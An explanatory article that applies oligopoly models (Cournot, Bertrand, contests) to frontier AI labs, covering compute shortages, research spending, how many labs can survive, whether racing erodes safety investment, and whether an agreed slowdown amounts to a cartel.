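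Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand were growing about tenfold. Those measures are rough because they count tokens regardless of the size of the model that produced them, and more efficient models could relieve much of the pressure on supply. Epoch AI expected the shortage to raise token prices for large models. List prices had not clearly risen by the third quarter, when Anthropic was still cutting some of its own.

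### Paying for better models

Labs also spend on research, and here the Cournot and Bertrand models differ sharply. Suppose two firms can each pay a fixed outlay of 3 to cut their unit cost from 3 to 2, and then compete in the usual market. Profits after the outlay are:

| | Neither invests | One invests | Both invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 9 each | 10.4 for the investor, 7.1 for the rival | 8.1 each |
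| Bertrand | 0 each | 6 for the investor, 0 for the rival | −3 each |

A Cournot firm gains by investing whether or not its rival invests. Both therefore invest, and each earns a profit of 8.1 instead of the 9 it would have earned if neither had. The price drops from 6 to 5.33. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 4.2, which is more than the 1.8 the firms lose together.

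In the Bertrand model, a firm that invests alone gains 9 before the outlay, because its rival's cost is still 3. If both invest, the price falls to 2 and neither recovers any of its outlay. In one equilibrium, one firm invests and the other stays out, and buyers gain almost nothing because the price stays near 3. In another, each firm invests with probability 2/3. Firms are willing to randomize because investing has a 1/3 chance of bringing in 9, so the expected gain of 3 equals the outlay. Both invest with probability 4/9, and both then lose money.

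If research improves capability, making each unit worth 1 more to buyers instead of 1 cheaper to supply, every entry in the table stays the same.

In both models, a rival's spending makes a firm's own spending less worthwhile, so neither produces the race people often describe in AI development, where each lab spends more because the others do. Before subtracting the outlay, investing is worth 4.4 to a Cournot firm if its rival doesn't invest and 4.0 if its rival does. In the Bertrand model, the value falls from 9 to zero. Cournot firms invest because the gain still exceeds the outlay. A model of a race would need something more, such as a prize for finishing first. Patel seemed to have something like this in mind. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would gain much over $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei agreed there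 would be some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### Two models written for AI

Two papers from 2026 put several of these elements together. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, combine logit demand, in which buyers' tastes differ, with limits on inference capacity. A lab's price is then

p = c₀ + κ / (1 − Q/Q̄) + 1 / (1 − s).

Here c₀ is the basic cost of serving a token, Q̄ is the lab's capacity, s is its market share and κ sets how quickly congestion raises costs. With c₀ = 2, κ = 0.5 and a third of the market, a lab charges 4.50 when half its capacity is in use and 8.50 when 90% is. The oligopoly markup is 1.50 in both cases, so the whole increase comes from higher marginal cost. A lab can therefore raise its price sharply during a shortage without gaining any market power.

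Zhang and Zhang also derive what they call the Red Queen effect. Buyers compare AI models, so a model loses value when the frontier advances, even though the model itself hasn't changed. It loses value faster when there are more competitors and when buyers care more about capability. This formalizes Patel's reply to Amodei, but the theorem gives only how much a lab must spend to keep up, not whether keeping up is profitable. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a rival's progress also reduces the return on further capability for any lab with less than half the market, much as in the Cournot example.

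*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) studies AI and renewable energy. In one extension, two developers choose capability first and prices second. Buyers differ in how much they value capability, and running costs depend on capability but not on sales. If the two models are equally capable, both prices fall to zero, as in the Bertrand model. If they differ in capability, both developers can charge more than zero. Suppose buyers' valuations of the better model are spread evenly from 0 to 7, and each buyer values the weaker model half as much. The better model then sells for 2 and the weaker one for 0.50, and the better model brings in eight times as much revenue.

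Gui and Dai could solve for developers' capability choices only numerically. They found that competition lowers the return to extra capability and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs, although in a large enough market both developers still choose frontier capability. A small market supports only one developer.

### How many labs can survive?

Suppose every lab in the research example must pay the outlay of 3 to take part. With n Cournot labs, each earns 100/(n + 1)² before the outlay. Four labs earn 4 each and survive, but a fifth would reduce each lab's earnings to 2.8, which is less than the outlay. If the outlay rises to 9, only two labs can survive. If the number of buyers also triples, four can survive again. The number of labs therefore depends on how training costs grow relative to the market. Under Bertrand competition with identical products, only one lab survives in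 any of these cases.

Amodei bases his forecast of three or four labs on entry costs. A newcomer might need $100 billion and rare expertise, and its entry would lower the margins it hoped to earn. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also stress high entry costs and warn that economies of scale could concentrate the market. A 2026 article in the *Minnesota Law Review* argues that AI is nevertheless not a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

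If the labs' models were identical, training would look like a natural monopoly, since a second lab would pay to repeat work the first had already done. The argument for a single lab is weaker when the models suit different buyers, or when no lab can get enough compute to serve everyone. Even duplicated training can be worth its cost. If training costs each lab 3, moving from one Cournot lab to two raises the combined gains of buyers and labs from 34.5 to 38.4 by lowering the price from 7 to 5.33. If training costs each lab 9, the second lab costs more than it adds.

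User data could reduce the number of labs further. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a better AI model attracts more users, whose feedback improves it. If labs learn from this data faster than it goes out of date, equal competition becomes unstable and one lab takes over. Patel pointed to an opposing force, the speed at which new training methods spread between companies.

The current number of labs is a poor guide to how many can last, because investors are still covering large losses. Cape Fear Advisors cites audited accounts in which OpenAI's 2025 costs exceed its revenue by about $21 billion. That loss could be an investment in a profitable oligopoly, or it could be the kind of loss that results in the Bertrand example when both firms invest.

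Amodei also said his forecast could fail if AI systems learn to build frontier models themselves, because the expertise that now keeps newcomers out could then become available to anyone. He thought this would remove barriers to entry across the whole economy, not just in AI, and said he didn't know what would happen then.

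## Does competition make labs spend less on safety?

Safety investment is the money and compute a lab spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of harm from its models. Whether competition reduces this investment depends on how safety affects the lab. A safer model can save its seller money by causing fewer accidents. With a more dangerous technology, the safe choice may be to stop developing it, and a lab that slows down may lose a valuable prize to a rival. Economists have used the Cournot model to study both accidents and the decision to stop. The argument that racing labs neglect safety comes mostly from models that are neither Cournot nor Bertrand.

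### When safety saves money

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but bad legal advice about a cancelled booking can damage its reputation. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, adds safety data of its own and chooses its output as in the Cournot model. A firm's unit cost is

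base cost + h / N^β,

where N is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, h is the size of its accident costs and β measures how quickly more data reduces them.

Safety works here like the cost-cutting research in the earlier Cournot example. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more. Some of those sales come from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Each firm therefore aims for more safety than would maximize the industry's profit. With two firms, β = 1 and products halfway between unrelated and identical (a substitutability of 0.5), a cost reduction is worth 4/3 times as much to a firm as to the industry. Each firm's safety target grows with the square root of that value, so it is about 15% above the industry's optimum.

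The safety level that maximizes the firms' joint profits is a low standard because it ignores buyers. By Tsoy's formulas, the two firms aim about 13% below the level that maximizes profits and buyers' surplus together. It takes eight firms to exceed that level, and each then aims about 28% lower than it did with two, because it sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents. Competing firms thus choose more safety than they would as a cartel, but each chooses less as more competitors enter.

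Frontier labs are more like the provider in this model than the travel agencies. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. If the two sides have equal bargaining power over a flat fee, and the usefulness of the provider's data grows with the square root of its quantity, the provider collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. As long as the firms are also collecting data, the shortfall wastes money but doesn't reduce safety, because each firm collects the missing data itself.

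Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If switching is costly for customers, competition lowers the providers' fees but doesn't change their safety investment. If switching is free, providers undercut each other, much as in the Bertrand model, until they earn nothing and leave the market. Firms that rely on an open-weight model generally end up with less safety, because no provider does the shared safety work.

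The model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more data and cost the seller money. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The seller has no such financial incentive to prevent a disaster that mostly harms other people.

### When safety means stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits from what they have built. When deciding whether to continue, a firm compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profit with the rate at which disaster strikes.

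In the paper's Cournot example, progress lowers a firm's unit cost, which is c₀e^(−δt) after t years of development. (The paper leaves the unit of time open.) With demand P = a − b(q₁ + q₂), firm i earns

(a − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)² / (9b).

If both firms have the same unit cost c, continuing raises a firm's profit at the rate 4δc/(a − c). Suppose a = 5, c₀ = 1, δ = 1 and the disaster rate is 0.5 a year. Profit initially grows at a rate of 1, twice the disaster rate, so both firms continue. The growth rate falls to the disaster rate after 0.588 years, when unit cost has fallen to 0.56.

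Development does not continue past that point in any equilibrium. Beyond it, a firm would stop if its rival had stopped, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, so either can stop knowing that its rival will follow. Development also does not end before 0.511 years, which is when a firm would stop if its rival still had its original costs. The chance of a disaster during development is between 22.5% and 25.5%.

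Despite the narrow range, competition accounts for all of the risk in this example. The paper does not report this, but the same formulas imply that the firms would never start if a single decision bound them both. When both advance, each takes sales from the other, so their profits grow at only 2δc/(a − c). That rate starts at 0.5, which is no higher than the disaster rate, and then falls.

Firms stop sooner in a richer market. If a is 9, continuing raises a firm's profit at a rate of only 0.5 at the start, so neither firm begins. Both already earn so much that lower costs would raise their profits by a smaller proportion, while a disaster would still wipe out all of their profits.

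The paper assumes that profits are always positive, which rules out tied Bertrand firms, but its logic suggests that such firms would be much more reckless. They would have no profit to lose in a disaster, and they could earn some by pulling ahead. Unless they expected to earn something later, no level of risk would deter them. This is a deduction from the model and not one of its results, but it gives a reason to think that higher profit margins could make labs more careful.

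Stopping is harder when firms learn about each other's decisions late. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Fudenberg and Koh give a second example in which a race leads to disaster after one year on average. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever. If news arrives fast enough, both firms stop, though possibly a little late because each would rather stop second.

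Distrust can do more damage, because if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. In the second example, when news takes two years on average, the formulas imply that this happens only if a firm puts the chance of a rational rival below about 9%. Faster news can make cooperation harder at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped.

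### Slowing down together

A firm in *Racing to Ruin* cannot restart after stopping. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed, and there is danger only when the most capable model is ahead of safety research. Firms that keep level with safety research are "pacing".

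In one of the paper's examples, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers it by 1. Safety research moves at half of full speed, so racing adds half a unit of capability per unit of time compared with pacing. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (2 − 1) × ½ = 0.5. If only one races, its profit grows faster by 2 × ½ = 1. These two numbers are the thresholds for the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race. Below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain pacing. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the thresholds, pacing and unconditional racing are both equilibria, even though the two firms prefer pacing.

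In the middle range, the threat of a race can sustain pacing, just as the threat of a price war sustains tacit collusion. Secrecy weakens the threat, because a lab that races on unreleased models can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that labs let outside evaluators track their internal models. Even then, pacing may come too late, because once capability is far enough ahead of safety research, the firms do better by continuing to race than by waiting for safety to catch up.

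### When safety costs a place in the race

In a contest model, firms spend to raise their chance of winning a prize. The model has no product market, so firms don't set quantities, as in Cournot, or prices, as in Bertrand. Contest models suit the argument that the first lab to build very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have labs buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Leaving out constants, their two equations are

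performance = (performance compute)^β
safety = (safety compute)^α / performance^θ,

where safety is a lab's odds of not causing a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how well compute produces safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Higher compute prices make identical labs safer only if θ > α/β. Suppose a lab halves its compute for both safety and performance, and α = β = 0.5. Less safety work makes the system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to keep safe. If θ = 2, the second effect is larger and the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%. If θ = 0.5, they fall by 16%. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. They also found that a small subsidy to one lab can raise the risk of disaster, while a large enough subsidy makes disaster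 very unlikely, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and the lab can afford to spend on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting the same resources among more labs raises risk, because the labs then put more of those resources into speed. Giving the industry more resources can raise or lower risk, depending on whether the number of labs is above or below a critical value.

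*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how large the effect of racing might be in a scenario that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. Slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab.

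| Scenario | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one research share for every lab to maximize their joint payoff. Racing labs go faster because arriving early improves their chance of the prize and because each of the three labs counts only a third of the risk its speed adds. Removing the prize for speed closes about 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If the labs already count all the risk they add, removing it closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, so the prize for speed has the larger effect in this scenario, but it and the uncounted risk reinforce each other.

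Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that labs race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize motive would have to be if labs did race, but it is not a forecast or evidence that they will. The 69 months also depend on labs losing only 3% a year from delay. Under a rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

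### Mergers, compute prices, liability and audits

Mergers look best in the models of racing and stopping. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. In the Cournot example from *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist would never start, because its profit of (a − c)²/(4b) grows at the same rate as the profit of two firms advancing together. The case for mergers is mixed for ordinary accidents. With fewer firms downstream, each would aim for more safety, but Tsoy's provider would have fewer customers to pay for its own safety work. A merger also raises prices, as in the earlier example market.

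Regulators can't tell whether taxing compute would improve safety unless they know how θ compares with α/β. Paying for safety work is more reliable in Tsoy's model, provided the money goes to whoever does the additional work.

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the fee to cover it. New liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents but shrinks the market that funds prevention, so it raises safety only if more data can prevent enough of the accidents. Catastrophes are a harder case because a court cannot collect from a company that the disaster has destroyed. Liability would have to make labs pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

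In Tsoy's model, audits that enforce a minimum level of safety raise safety unless the standard is so strict that the provider leaves the market. In a race, labs offset part of the benefit. Gan finds that if every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs put all the rest into research. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% if a common rule also set the labs' speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race.

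### Is an agreed slowdown a cartel?

An agreed slowdown resembles a cartel's output cut in that all the participants gain if everyone holds back, but each would gain more by cheating. In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares only once, so a voluntary pledge fails. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can sustain such a pledge because they keep watching each other and can retaliate.

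Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs to slow down. In the earlier research example, two Cournot firms would both profit from agreeing not to invest, while buyers would lose more than the firms gained. The firms would want this agreement even if the research were perfectly safe, so a lab's support for a slowdown is weak evidence that one is needed.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing capability development so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of other labs supported the idea. Chatbot subscribers sued that month, alleging that this public support amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

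The usual analysis of oligopoly counts only profits and buyers' surplus, and leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose the two Cournot firms in the example market jointly cut output from 6 units to 4.5. Buyers lose 7.9 and the firms gain 2.25, a net loss of about 5.6. If each unit sold also does more than 3.75 of harm to outsiders, selling 1.5 fewer units prevents enough harm to outweigh that loss. A risk of catastrophe is harm of this kind, but there is no agreed figure for it. Gan's common rule doesn't supply one, since it maximizes the labs' own payoff and leaves out buyers and the public.

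A slowdown also differs from an output cut because it limits research rather than sales. The labs could use the freed compute to serve customers, which might even lower prices for a time, but buyers would wait longer for better models. An agreement that also covered prices or output would add the usual harm of a cartel without slowing development any further.
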